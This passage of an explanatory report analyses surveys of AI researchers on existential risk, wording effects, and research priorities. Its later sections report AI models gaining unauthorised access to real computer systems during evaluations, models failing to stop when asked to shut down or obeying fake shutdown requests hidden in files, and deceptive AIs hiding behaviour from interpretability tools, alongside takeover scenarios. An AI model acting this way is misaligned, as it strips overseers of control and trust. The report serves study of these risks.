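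The summit respondents had a similar problem with "disempowerment". One didn't count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even if humans as they exist today were gone. Another reserved the word for futures in which humanity had lost control and few or none of its values survived, so deliberately handing control to a successor species with human values wouldn't count. Someone else put the probability of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that such a future might not be bad. One asked how much control most people have over their time even today.

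Two of these people could expect the same future and give very different answers. Suppose both think there is a 30% chance that AI systems end up running the world in a way people would endorse, and a 10% chance of something terrible. One counts only the terrible outcome and answers 10%, while the other counts both and answers 40%. The summit's median of 25% is the middle answer from people who were, to some extent, answering different questions, so it shouldn't appear in a headline as a 25% chance of extinction.

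### What happened when AI Impacts varied the wording

Comments can show that wording matters to some people, but not how much it changes a whole group's answers. Measuring that requires giving different versions of a question to random groups and comparing the results. Nobody appears to have done this with alignment researchers in the surveys discussed here, but AI Impacts has done it with machine-learning researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a late 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. Its forecasts are out of date and come from a different population, but the differences between question versions are still informative.

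Each respondent saw one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species":

| Cause named in the question | Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

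Losing control of AI is one way that AI advances could lead to extinction, so the second number in each column should be no higher than the first. It is higher, and probably not by chance, since the difference in means is about 2.7 times its standard error. In 2022, a smaller group answered the first two versions. Their medians were the same as these, and their means differed in the same direction. This is probably because a named cause gives people a story to imagine, and a specific story can feel more probable than the vaguer category that contains it.

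The narrower question also got the higher answer in the comparison between the scenarios survey and Bensinger's, but the means differed by 17 points there and only 3 here. This makes it more credible that wording explains part of the older gap, though probably not all of it. The median exaggerates the effect a little because people like round numbers. When many answers are exactly 5% or 10%, a small shift in the group's answers can double the median.

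The format of the answer may also have mattered. Grace and colleagues also asked everyone to assume that high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, would exist some day. Respondents then divided 100% among possible outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The mean for "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example, was 9%, well below the 14% to 19% from the direct questions. This is surprising, because this question assumed that very powerful AI would arrive and the direct questions didn't. Perhaps people give disaster a lower probability when they have to divide 100% among all the outcomes. The comparison wasn't randomised, though, and the questions also worded the outcome differently.

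Dates were even more sensitive to wording. Some respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated the same for every occupation. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, a gap of 69 years between nearly identical achievements. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also found gaps of more than sixty years. Grace and colleagues don't know why. The people asked about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers one by one, which may have made full automation seem harder. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

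In a further experiment, half the respondents gave the years by which they thought an event had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening, and the other half gave the chance that it would happen by fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The 50% point for machines doing every task was 17 years away in the first group and 34 in the second.

The summit's organisers asked for the year with a 50% chance of AGI, a format that produced earlier dates in AI Impacts' survey, but they defined AGI in terms of jobs, which produced later ones. Their definition also required more than 90% of roles, whereas AI Impacts required all of them. Subtracting 2033 from 2047 or 2116 therefore wouldn't show how much sooner alignment researchers expect AGI than other AI researchers do. Most of the difference may well be real, since even the latest 50% date from a summit respondent was 2045, but its size depends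 on which AI Impacts question one uses for the comparison.

Surveys are even harder to compare when they differ in several ways at once. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event had a median between 40% and 60% on a version of AI Impacts' first question, compared with 5% in the original survey. The audience had chosen to attend an event about the subject, picked from wide bands instead of giving exact numbers, saw an added parenthesis about "unimpeded" progress, and answered more than two years later. The paper lists all these differences as possible causes, but its results can't show how much each contributed to the gap.

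The largest effect of wording was in a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, which Grace and colleagues discuss as a warning. College graduates put the risk of extinction from AI nearly a million times lower when they first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". If experts respond the same way, we might learn almost nothing from a median of 5%.

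AI Impacts gives some reasons to doubt that it does. Someone who thinks the risk is one in a million but feels obliged to give a whole-number percentage would write 0 or 1, not 5. Respondents who had thought a lot about the effects of very capable machines gave numbers similar to or somewhat higher than those of other respondents, although they had had more time to notice other small risks and revise their views. As far as Grace knew, the result had also been seen only once. The scenarios survey adds a little evidence, since its list of answers began with one in a million and the median was still 10%. Wording seems able to change alignment researchers' numbers by a factor of three, but there is no sign that it changes them by a factor of a million.

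### Do such questions exaggerate the risk?

Some AI researchers think asking about extinction at all produces alarming answers. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said he had declined to take AI Impacts' 2023 survey after reading it. He thought many questions were written from a doomer's perspective, and he objected to those that required assuming machines would one day outperform people at everything. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions called for speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

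The survey's results bear on both complaints. The question that assumed high-level machine intelligence produced the lowest mean of the four, and the direct extinction questions did not assume it. Adding a rough mechanism, loss of control, raised the answers. Van Erven may still be right that people can't think carefully about a disaster with no details, but supplying details wouldn't necessarily lower the numbers.

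Grace told Scientific American that it matters whether most AI researchers regard existential risk as a concern, and that at least one survey should include the question. She later added in an FAQ that half the respondents considered everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before the survey mentioned extinction, even as an example. People who had thought little or very little about the subject gave the same median as everyone else, 5%, so the figure didn't come from committed worriers.

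This is a good answer to the suspicion that activists filled in the survey, but a weaker one to Dietterich, because people who have barely thought about extinction are the most likely to take a cue from the question. All the versions mentioned extinction, so comparing them can't show how mentioning it affected the answers. Grace concedes that the results also don't separate the probability of literal extinction from that of other extremely bad outcomes, and that calling all of it a "risk of extinction" can mislead. Scientific American describes headlines that did this, reporting a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity.

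### The question behind the 3%

Surveys can avoid suggesting extinction to respondents by asking an open question. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked one in a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in June and July 2024, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?*. They criticise AI Impacts for treating respondents as forecasters and leaving no room for other ways to think about risk. They found that only about 3% of researchers prioritise existential risk, which seems to flatly contradict AI Impacts' results.

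The exact question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The same team's RAi UK article shortens it to "What worries you most about AI?", dropping the explicit limit to one thing. The researchers sorted 3,718 written answers into 51 categories, with up to three per answer. "Existential risk" got 3.4%. Worries were so scattered that the largest category, malicious use, got only 10.6%, and misinformation got 8.8%.

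The 3.4% for existential risk also depends on how the coders divided the answers. They counted alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%) separately. Their example of disempowerment is an answer about humans eventually losing power as AI systems become more capable and general. AI Impacts' extinction question would have covered that loss if it was permanent and severe. Adding these three categories to existential risk gives at most 10.4%, and less if some answers fell into more than one category. This total overstates existential worry, since a person can worry about controlling AI without expecting a catastrophe, but it shows that the broader group of concerns was about as common as concern about malicious use.

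O'Donovan and colleagues measured which worry researchers put first, while AI Impacts measured how likely they thought a catastrophe was. A researcher who puts extinction at 10% and mass unemployment at 80% might well name jobs. Another might put extinction at 1% and still name it because it would be so much worse. In AI Impacts' survey, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and at least half gave extinction or something similar a 5% chance or more, so many respondents must have held both views. In its headline, RAi UK asks whether AI researchers are concerned about the existential threat and answers that O'Donovan and colleagues' survey "suggests not", but respondents could name only one worry and had no way to report a second.

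## Reading the rankings of research directions

Researchers' answers about which work would help are at least as hard to interpret as their answers about how worried they are. Someone who calls a line of work "promising" could mean that it will probably succeed, that success would matter a lot, that too few people are doing it, or that it should get the next dollar or researcher.

These judgements can conflict. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda put mechanistic interpretability in the "big if true" category, meaning that its payoff could be large but success was not guaranteed. Ajeya Cotra, another interviewee, compared it with black-box evaluations, which test a model for dangerous properties by studying its behaviour without looking inside. She thought evaluations could provide up to 85% of what was needed. People hoped that interpretability would provide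 100% after some breakthroughs, but she doubted there was time for them.

Suppose, with invented odds, that evaluations have a 90% chance of providing their 85% of what is needed, and interpretability has a 20% chance of providing its 100%. On average, evaluations would provide about 77% and interpretability 20%. A person who believed this would rank evaluations first if asked what is likely to work, and interpretability first if asked what would be most useful if it worked. If a hundred teams already worked on evaluations and only two on interpretability, the same person might also want the next researcher to work on interpretability.

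The surveys asked for different judgements:

| Survey | What respondents judged | Closest meaning of "promising" |
|---|---|---|
| Berg and colleagues, 2024 | How promising each technical direction was | Left to the respondent |
| *Big Picture AI Safety*, 2023 to 2024 | Which research direction or other activity "will reduce existential risk the most" | Likely to work and useful if it works, combined |
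| O'Brien and colleagues, 2024 to 2025 | Whether solving an area's main problems would greatly reduce severe harm, and whether $10 million would bring significant progress | Useful if it works, and likely to advance on a modest budget, scored separately |
| Summit survey, 2026 | Whether each area should get more or fewer resources "on the current margin" | Deserving the next dollar or researcher |

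AE Studio's wording was the most open to interpretation. In a forum discussion of its parallel survey of effective altruists, AE Studio conceded that respondents could call every cause very promising but couldn't make every cause a top funding priority. A critic who works on a larger survey of the same movement added that "promising" can suggest something new and undeveloped. Someone might call a small area promising and still want a bigger, established one to get more resources.

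AE Studio's respondents found global health and animal welfare more promising than AI risk. In the larger survey, which asked about resources, the most involved people ranked AI risk and biosecurity highest. The two surveys also had different samples, so the wording of the questions may explain only part of the difference in rankings.

### The rankings from 2023 and 2024

Berg and colleagues took their list of research directions from a published overview of current alignment work. Their respondents were most enthusiastic about evaluations and interpretability, followed by prosaic alignment, which means making models built with current training methods behave well, for example by fine-tuning them or removing deceptive tendencies. They were less keen on having AI systems do the alignment work themselves, the idea behind OpenAI's "superalignment" project. They ranked theory last, the work of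 figuring out on paper what a safe system would be like. Theory includes designs that come with a proof of safety and research on corrigibility, or whether a system lets people correct it. Respondents also predicted this order accurately when asked what their colleagues thought.

McLean's interviewees could name any activity, technical or not. Six named mechanistic interpretability and two spoke against it. Four named black-box evaluations, and four named governance research, which studies how laws, agreements and institutions could control AI development. One of those four wanted to know how an international watchdog could detect someone training a large model. Two people favoured ways to control a dangerous system without changing its goals, such as a reliable off-switch or countermeasures that would catch it misbehaving.

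A lead of six to four among 17 people is small, especially as McLean didn't hold a vote, so the reasons people gave are more useful than the ranking. Evan Hubinger considered interpretability essential because he thought deception was the main thing to test for and no other method could rule it out. Others saw interpretability as a gamble because neural networks might have no structure that people can understand. Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt wanted evaluations to get a larger share of the work than they had at the time, which is more about where the next researcher should work than about which field is better.

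Hubinger's reason holds only if a deceptive model can't hide from interpretability tools. CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking* reports that in 2026, 84% of the forum readers surveyed agreed that deceptive AIs would be able to hide unwanted behaviour from these tools. CaML's 14 panellists disagreed widely and averaged only +0.4 on a scale from −5 to +5. One thought hiding would become a problem only if developers trained the model hard against the tools or gave it a large say in training its successor. Someone could agree with the forum majority and still value interpretability for other purposes, such as finding out why a model failed.

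### The verdict that the field is not on track

A direction can rank first and still be inadequate. AE Studio's respondents generally did not think alignment research was on track to solve alignment before AGI, or that current work covered the plausible approaches well. They were still fairly optimistic about making significant progress before AGI, more so than they expected their colleagues to be. These answers are compatible because significant progress can fall well short of a solution.

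Berg and colleagues concluded that the field should pursue more neglected approaches. They suspected that researchers preferred evaluations and interpretability because such work offers quick, measurable and prestigious results. They called these directions "something of a local optimum", meaning better than nearby alternatives but probably not the best available.

AE Studio declared an interest in this conclusion. It wants to work on neglected approaches, and says that most of them would fall into the theory category, which came last. It published its anonymised data, so readers can check the ranking. The explanation is harder to check, because the questionnaire didn't ask why people preferred the directions they did. Hubinger and Cotra, at least, gave McLean reasons unrelated to prestige.

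The finding of poor coverage is better support for AE Studio's conclusion than the finding that the field is not on track. A field could be off track because it has the wrong approaches, but it could also have too few people or too little time, in which case it might need more of the same work or slower AI development. AE Studio's warning that people shouldn't all abandon theory for interpretability is sound even if everyone agrees that interpretability is the best direction, because the thousandth person to join it might achieve less than the tenth person in theory.

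No one has since surveyed a similar group on the same question. In memos for the 2026 summit, attendees disagreed about how well alignment was going. Some thought it might be solvable and that developers had largely dealt with the worrying behaviour seen in models trained by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method. Others thought current models were misaligned in ways that would threaten humanity's existence if the models were more capable. Attendees also disagreed about having AI do the alignment work. Some treated this as a workable strategy, while others asked how it differed from building a superintelligence and hoping for the best.

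When CaML asked whether research on s-risks was on track and making good progress, only 3 of 73 forum readers agreed. The panel also disagreed, even though it leaned towards prioritizing this work over work on existential risk. One respondent said that progress was notoriously hard to judge because the area lacks clear feedback.

### Scoring importance and tractability separately

O'Brien and colleagues scored how promising each research area was by combining ratings of its importance and tractability. Respondents rated their agreement with two statements about each area they knew, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The importance statement was that solving the area's core problems and putting the solutions into practice would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI (more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage). The tractability statement was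 that about $10 million of extra funding over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The "promise" score is the product of the two average ratings, with a maximum of 25.

| Area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
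| Testing for deception, scheming, persuasion and awareness of being tested | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Testing for hacking abilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

The exact order means very little. If one of the three people who rated the importance of the top area had answered "agree" instead of "strongly agree", the area would have scored 19.83 and come third. With "neutral", it would have come sixth. Different people also rated different areas, about five each on average, so an area could do well because its raters were generous. Many raters presumably judged their own specialty, and because the survey was anonymous, O'Brien and colleagues couldn't check whether they favoured it.

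The broader pattern is more reliable. Nine of the top fifteen areas involve evaluating, detecting or monitoring harms, and some of these had many more raters. Sixteen people rated work on uncovering abilities that a model hides or that nobody has measured, and it came sixth with 18.59. AE Studio's respondents and McLean's interviewees also favoured evaluations, though they were asked different questions. That agreement is better evidence of researchers' enthusiasm for evaluations than any one of the three rankings.

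The low scores for theory are harder to combine with AE Studio's results because the two surveys asked about different kinds of theory. O'Brien and colleagues give examples from the general theory of machine learning, such as why training algorithms favour some solutions over others. AE Studio's category covered theories of how to make AI safe. A researcher could easily rate one low and the other high.

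Scoring importance and tractability separately shows differences that a single rating would hide. Respondents rated access control, which limits who and what can reach a model, as important as testing for deception (both 4.75). But they rated its tractability at only 2.75, which lowered its promise score to about 13. A funder with $10 million might reasonably decide not to fund it, while a government with $500 million might fund it first. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such security work needs larger programmes lasting several years.

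Two established alignment ideas also scored higher on importance than on tractability: eliciting latent knowledge, or getting a model to report what it knows (4.25 and 3.25), and iterated distillation and amplification, in which people use weaker AI systems to help train stronger ones (4.00 and 3.22). Understanding how language models reason and where they fail was on both the list of the fifteen most promising areas and the list of important areas with low tractability. O'Brien and colleagues said that areas on the promising list had to average at least 4 on both scales, but this area scored 3.5 on tractability, and another on the list scored 3.86.

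McLean asked about existential risk, which these scores don't measure. Research in an area could be excellent at preventing accidents that kill a few hundred people but contribute little to preventing extinction. The survey also covered only technical work, and respondents suggested 16 directions that weren't on the list of 105.

### What the summit attendees wanted more of

In the summit survey, attendees rated whether the people working on existential risk should put more or fewer resources into each area, from −2 for "much less" to +2 for "much more". Preventing people from seizing power with AI averaged +0.78, with 43 of 59 respondents wanting more. "Better futures", which means making the future go as well as possible beyond ensuring that humanity survives, averaged +0.51. Preventing takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14. Some attendees had read memos about human takeover before answering.

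The average for misaligned AI combines two groups that disagreed. Respondents who gave at least a 50% chance of AGI by 2032 leaned towards more resources, while those with later dates leaned substantially towards fewer. If researchers came to expect AGI a few years earlier, the field's priorities might therefore change too.

The organisers also asked which sub-fields most needed significantly more resources, allowing up to three choices from fourteen. People most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, advocacy aimed at companies, and relations between China and the US. Technical AI safety research ranked tenth, chosen by about nine of the 58 respondents (15%). If everyone had picked three options at random, about 21% would have chosen each one.

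A low score here doesn't necessarily mean that respondents thought an area was unimportant. One wrote that all the listed issues were extremely important and deserved much more support, so they had answered mainly based on how neglected each issue was. Another wanted the field to devote less of its effort to preventing bioterrorism with AI, because national security agencies would probably deal with it.

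### Growing budgets and fixed budgets

A forum commenter pointed out that respondents could understand "on the current margin" in two ways. Some may have pictured the field growing and voted for more of nearly everything, while others may have pictured a fixed total, where more for one area means less for another.

Two hypothetical respondents, Amina and Jonas, agree about everything. Both think an extra million dollars would do the most good if spent on preventing people from seizing power with AI, somewhat less if spent on work towards better futures, and less again, though still a fair amount, if spent on preventing takeover by misaligned AI.

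Amina assumes that the field's budget is growing and decides which areas should get some of the new money. She ticks "much more" for human takeover and "more" for better futures and misaligned AI. Jonas assumes that the budget is fixed, so any increase requires a cut elsewhere. He gives the same answers as Amina for human takeover and better futures, but ticks "less" for misaligned AI because he thinks the last million spent there does the least good.

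On misaligned AI, Amina scores +1 and Jonas −1. Their average is zero, and a reader would think they disagreed about the danger. If all the summit respondents had shared Amina and Jonas's beliefs, and about 57% had assumed a fixed budget as Jonas did, the average would have been −0.14, the figure the organisers found.

Different readings of the question can't be the whole explanation, because they give no obvious reason for respondents who expect AGI early to lean in the opposite direction from those who expect it late. Some of the disagreement is probably real, but the published averages don't show how much.

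Better wording can solve most of this problem. Brazilek and colleagues asked whether work on s-risks was more important "at the margin" than work on existential risk, and explained in a footnote that they meant where the next dollar is best spent, not which area matters more overall. Amina and Jonas would give the same answer if they were asked to choose between human takeover and misaligned AI in this way.

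The research direction that most needs more money might not be the one that most needs more researchers. The summit memos generally described AI safety as short of talent, not funding. An area with money but nobody to lead new projects needs experienced people more than another grant. One attendee thought the sub-field question depended heavily on who gave the money and how they distributed it.

Whether a topic is neglected also depends on the comparison, so people who give opposite answers could both be right. CaML asked whether the AI safety community neglects non-human suffering, and this question got the widest spread of answers from forum readers. CaML suggests that people who agreed compared the attention the subject gets with how much suffering is at stake, while those who disagreed compared it with the attention most people give it. On the panel, one person who agreed argued that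 animals probably experience most suffering, yet few safety researchers take it seriously. One who disagreed said the subject was relatively overrepresented compared with what people in general think.

### Whether researchers changed their minds after 2024

Evaluations and interpretability came first in AE Studio's 2024 survey, and technical safety research came tenth in the survey at the 2026 summit. The two surveys had different respondents, questions and options, so these results don't show that researchers lost faith in technical work and turned to politics.

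AE Studio listed only technical directions, so policy couldn't have come first however much respondents cared about it. Many evidently did care, since more than 60% supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. McLean's interviewees showed a similar interest in policy at about the same time. When asked what would have prevented a catastrophe in a world where the safety community succeeded, eight emphasised technical solutions and seven emphasised regulation, although two others were unenthusiastic about regulation.

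The samples also differed. AE Studio reached mostly young technical researchers through a forum post, while the summit's organisers invited leaders from across the field, including people who work on policy. The same researcher could also have given both answers, if they thought interpretability was the best technical direction but policy work had a greater shortage of people.

Even the same person, asked the same question about resources, could answer differently without changing their mind about any method. By one count, the number of technical safety researchers roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025. Someone who wanted more technical research in 2022 might think by 2026 that it had enough, and that the next dollar should go elsewhere. Detecting a change of mind about the methods would require asking the same people the same questions twice, with separate questions about how well they expect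 each direction to work and how many people it already has.

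## Finding the assumptions that respondents share and dispute

How researchers rank research directions depends on their beliefs about the danger from AI, and surveys often don't ask about those beliefs. For example, when Evan Hubinger argued for interpretability, he assumed that advanced AI systems might try to deceive people and that they couldn't also fool interpretability tools. A researcher who knew just as much about interpretability but rejected either assumption could rank it much lower.

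A reader can identify the assumptions behind an answer by listing what would have to be true for it to make sense, then checking whether other questions in the survey tested any of them. Sometimes this shows that two groups disagree for a reason other than the obvious one.

### Working through one answer

Respondents in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* rated the statement "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.29 and academics 2.93. The safety group had about ten people, based on its published share of the sample, but probably only seven answered these questions. If seven did, at least five of them strongly disagreed and none agreed.

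The word "always" makes the statement easy to reject, because a person only has to think of one way the off-switch could fail. People might not notice the bad behaviour until it was too late. The system might resist, or copies of it might be running on machines that its operators don't control. The people in charge might not want to stop it, perhaps because their business depends on it. The equipment could also be hard to turn off. Ben Cottier, one of McLean's interviewees, wanted research on off-switches because engineers design data centres to keep running through power cuts and similar failures.

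Field asked directly about only one of these, the system's resistance, in a statement about self-preservation. The full set of averages shows how it compares with the others:

| Statement (shortened) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have a welfare of their own that we should care about | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
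| Existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
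| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Safety researchers and academics differ by 1.64 points on switching off but by only 0.36 points on self-preservation, a difference that could easily be chance in a group this small. They would disagree more about self-preservation if the expectation of resistance explained their disagreement about switching off. Either the safety researchers were also relying on something else in the list, or they thought a system with a drive for self-preservation would be much better at acting on it. Field didn't ask about either possibility.

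Among respondents who knew at least a fair amount about "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of other respondents. A worry about failing to notice bad behaviour may explain the difference, but people who know the term have probably heard the other arguments for doubting that we can always turn AIs off too.

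Even the premise that a system will resist shutdown contains further assumptions, which Thorstad (2026) sets out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. The usual argument is that staying switched on helps with almost any goal, so a capable system will tend to avoid shutdown. Thorstad replies that a system may have many goals at once, including respect for what people want, and something that serves one goal may not serve them all together. The argument also has to work in the case that matters most, where the system's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. Such a catastrophe would ruin many of the goals that staying on was supposed to serve. Anyone who relies on this argument therefore also needs a belief about what the system would value, and how much. "Self-preservation drives will emerge" leaves out that belief, so two people could agree with the statement and still disagree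 about the danger.

### Human-level AI from today's kind of model

Seven of the interviewees in *Big Picture AI Safety* expected the first human-level AI to be broadly similar to language models such as GPT-4, with better training and added software to help it plan and act. Four expected something quite different. Two of the seven thought researchers should concentrate on today's kind of model regardless of how likely it was to reach human level, because nobody can yet study its successor, so their expectation was at least partly a working assumption.

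The safety researchers Field surveyed leaned towards thinking that existing paradigms can produce AGI (3.57), while the academics leaned against it (2.40). The group most worried about AI had the most confidence in current methods, which makes sense if people who doubt those methods see less reason to work on safety. Field asked what existing methods can do, whereas McLean asked what the first human-level system would look like. A person could believe that current methods will eventually succeed and still expect a better one to get there first. Field also defined AGI as systems better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, which leaves out most of the work people do.

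McLean recorded the doubters' reasons, so we can compare them with what happened next. Adam Gleave thought developers might run out of training data. Daniel Filan pointed out that many people had once expected general intelligence to resemble AlphaGo, which mastered the board game Go, and suspected they were now making the same mistake with language models.

By late 2026 no such replacement had arrived, and a shortage of data had not stopped progress. The AI company Anthropic publishes a "system card" with each major model, describing its abilities and safety tests. In April 2026, Anthropic reported a striking leap in benchmark scores for the language model Claude Mythos Preview. The June card (Anthropic, 2026) also describes that month's new system, released as Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, as a large language model. McLean's seven had allowed for changes in training and design, so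 these systems fit their prediction so far. But McLean asked about a system that could do essentially all economically valuable cognitive work. Anthropic's card for a later model, Claude Fable 5.1, judged the model well below the company's own researchers and engineers in AI research and development. Filan's warning could still prove right about the progress that remains before such a system exists.

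### Takeover by misaligned AI as the main danger

Seven of McLean's interviewees at least partly accepted the story in which an AI system with the wrong goals seizes control of the world. Two explicitly rejected it. One of them, Alex Turner, argued that the story assumed "literal genies" that misread every request, whereas language models usually understand what people mean. He thought an AI takeover was possible but would happen because a human asked for it. Nora Belrose put the probability of a takeover at around 1% and the probability of AI locking in extreme inequality at around 5%.

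The scenarios survey of 2020 compared the dangers more systematically. It told respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and then asked for the probability of each of five scenarios:

- A single hostile system quickly becomes capable of dominating the world. The organisers called this "Superintelligence", after Nick Bostrom's book.
- Several AI systems, which training has accidentally taught to seek influence, fail catastrophically once they are capable enough.
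- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence over the future.
- Developments in AI lead to a war that would not otherwise have been catastrophic.
- Someone deliberately misuses AI.

These probabilities are conditional on an AI catastrophe happening. A respondent who gave a scenario 50%, and who thought an AI catastrophe of any kind had a 10% chance, would be giving that scenario a 5% chance overall.

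The median for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and "other scenarios" had the highest median, at 20%. The first three scenarios involve misaligned AI, and the median respondent gave them 50% in total. This is more than the sum of the three medians, which is at most 37.5%, because the organisers added each person's three answers before taking the median.

Misaligned AI was the largest single theme, but the typical respondent gave it only about half of their probability. That half includes the scenario about easily measured goals, which isn't takeover in the usual sense because no system has to seize anything. The "other scenarios" category may have included further kinds of misalignment. Some respondents described the scenarios they had in mind, most of which had no public write-up. Respondents' median confidence in their answers was only 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked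 at random) to 6.

The organisers also reported that 69% of respondents had lowered their probability for the "Superintelligence" scenario since their first year in the field. Respondents may have come to think that some other catastrophe was more likely to happen first, so the organisers warn against concluding that most researchers had stopped believing in a sudden takeover by one system.

For example, a hypothetical researcher, Priya, starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that a single AI system takes over the world, and hasn't considered any other AI catastrophe. Later she decides there is a 25% chance that a war or the misuse of AI destroys civilisation before anyone builds such a system. Takeover can now happen only in the remaining 75% of cases, so its probability falls to 15%. Her total probability of an AI catastrophe doubles to 40%, and takeover's share of that total falls from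 100% to 37.5%. Priya would truthfully report that she had lowered her estimate of takeover, even though she hasn't changed her mind about what such a system could do or how quickly it could do it.

The closest real-world observations come from the summer of 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security evaluations, and another that the UK's AI Security Institute reported from its own testing. Anthropic says that the models in the three incidents were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The company afterwards raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with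 its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic said its arguments probably still supported "very low", but it made the change because it was less certain.

The incidents show that current models can take real, unauthorised actions while their developers believe they are contained. They are weak evidence that the models want power, because a model that breaks into a computer during what it takes to be an exercise may just be doing the exercise. They also don't help to rank the dangers of takeover and misuse. A model that can break into computers would also be useful to a human attacker, so the incidents could make both seem more likely.

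### Whether current systems stop when told to

The most direct evidence on resistance to shutdown comes from *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), which inserted a shutdown request partway through recordings of AI agents at work and recorded what the model did next. The model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from an authorised operator. Across 63,000 trials, the seven models tested failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on one benchmark of software tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% in sessions recorded from real developers. None of the models complied every time. The highest failure rate was 11.7%, for the open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B on the second benchmark.

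When models explained why they hadn't stopped, they often called the request suspicious, put the task first or said they were nearly finished. The theory of shutdown resistance roughly predicts that models will put the task first, although a model's explanation may not be its real reason. Doubt about who sent the request seems to matter a great deal. In a smaller set of trials without the signature check, Claude Fable 5's failure rate on the second benchmark rose from 0% to 23%. Some models had the opposite problem of obeying fake requests, which also weakens shutdown as a safety measure. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32 fake shutdown requests that the researchers had hidden in files it was reading.

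Biyani and colleagues measured whether a model stops when asked, not whether its operators can cut it off even if it doesn't. Operators of today's commercial models evidently can. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* records that access to both models stopped on 12 June 2026 after a US government directive. But in that case a company withdrew a product from its customers, and there was no sign that the models were trying to prevent it. Field's safety researchers could accept all of this and still reject the word "always", because the evidence doesn't cover copies outside the operators' control or operators who don't want to stop.

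### Hiding from interpretability tools

Of the forum readers CaML polled, 84% thought that deceptive AIs would be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools. The average answer from CaML's panel was close to neutral, but the answers had a standard deviation of 2.6, so many panellists leaned one way or the other and their answers largely cancelled out.

The 84% is the share of respondents who agreed with the statement, not the probability that it is true. CaML asked respondents to choose a point on the scale based on how likely they thought the statement was to be true, and to think about roughly the next two years. Someone who thought it 55% likely counts as agreeing, just like someone who was certain.

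CaML also defined deceptive AIs as AIs that are trying to hide features of themselves, so the question covers only whether they would succeed. Someone who thinks such systems won't exist in the next two years can still agree that they would be good at hiding, so the 84% doesn't show how many readers expect deceptive AI. It is also unclear whether "able to hide" means hiding from every tool or only some, and every time or just once. One forum commenter liked the idea of the polls but didn't know how to answer them, because their answers could move from one end of the scale to the other depending on the definitions.

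Research published in 2026 partly supports the forum readers. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), concludes that it is unclear whether current methods are good enough for the failures that matter most, and warns that deceptive behaviour may go undetected. Researchers usually test these methods by training a model to have a hidden habit and seeing whether the methods reveal it. In *Pando* (2026), a benchmark of this kind, when models explained their decisions honestly, questioning them worked at least as well as any method of looking inside. When they didn't, a few methods helped but most added little.

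*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) mentions an exercise in which teams that didn't know a model's hidden objective worked it out, partly by inspecting the model's internal features. But it reports that success depends strongly on how researchers trained the behavior into the model, so good benchmark results may reflect the training more than the tools.

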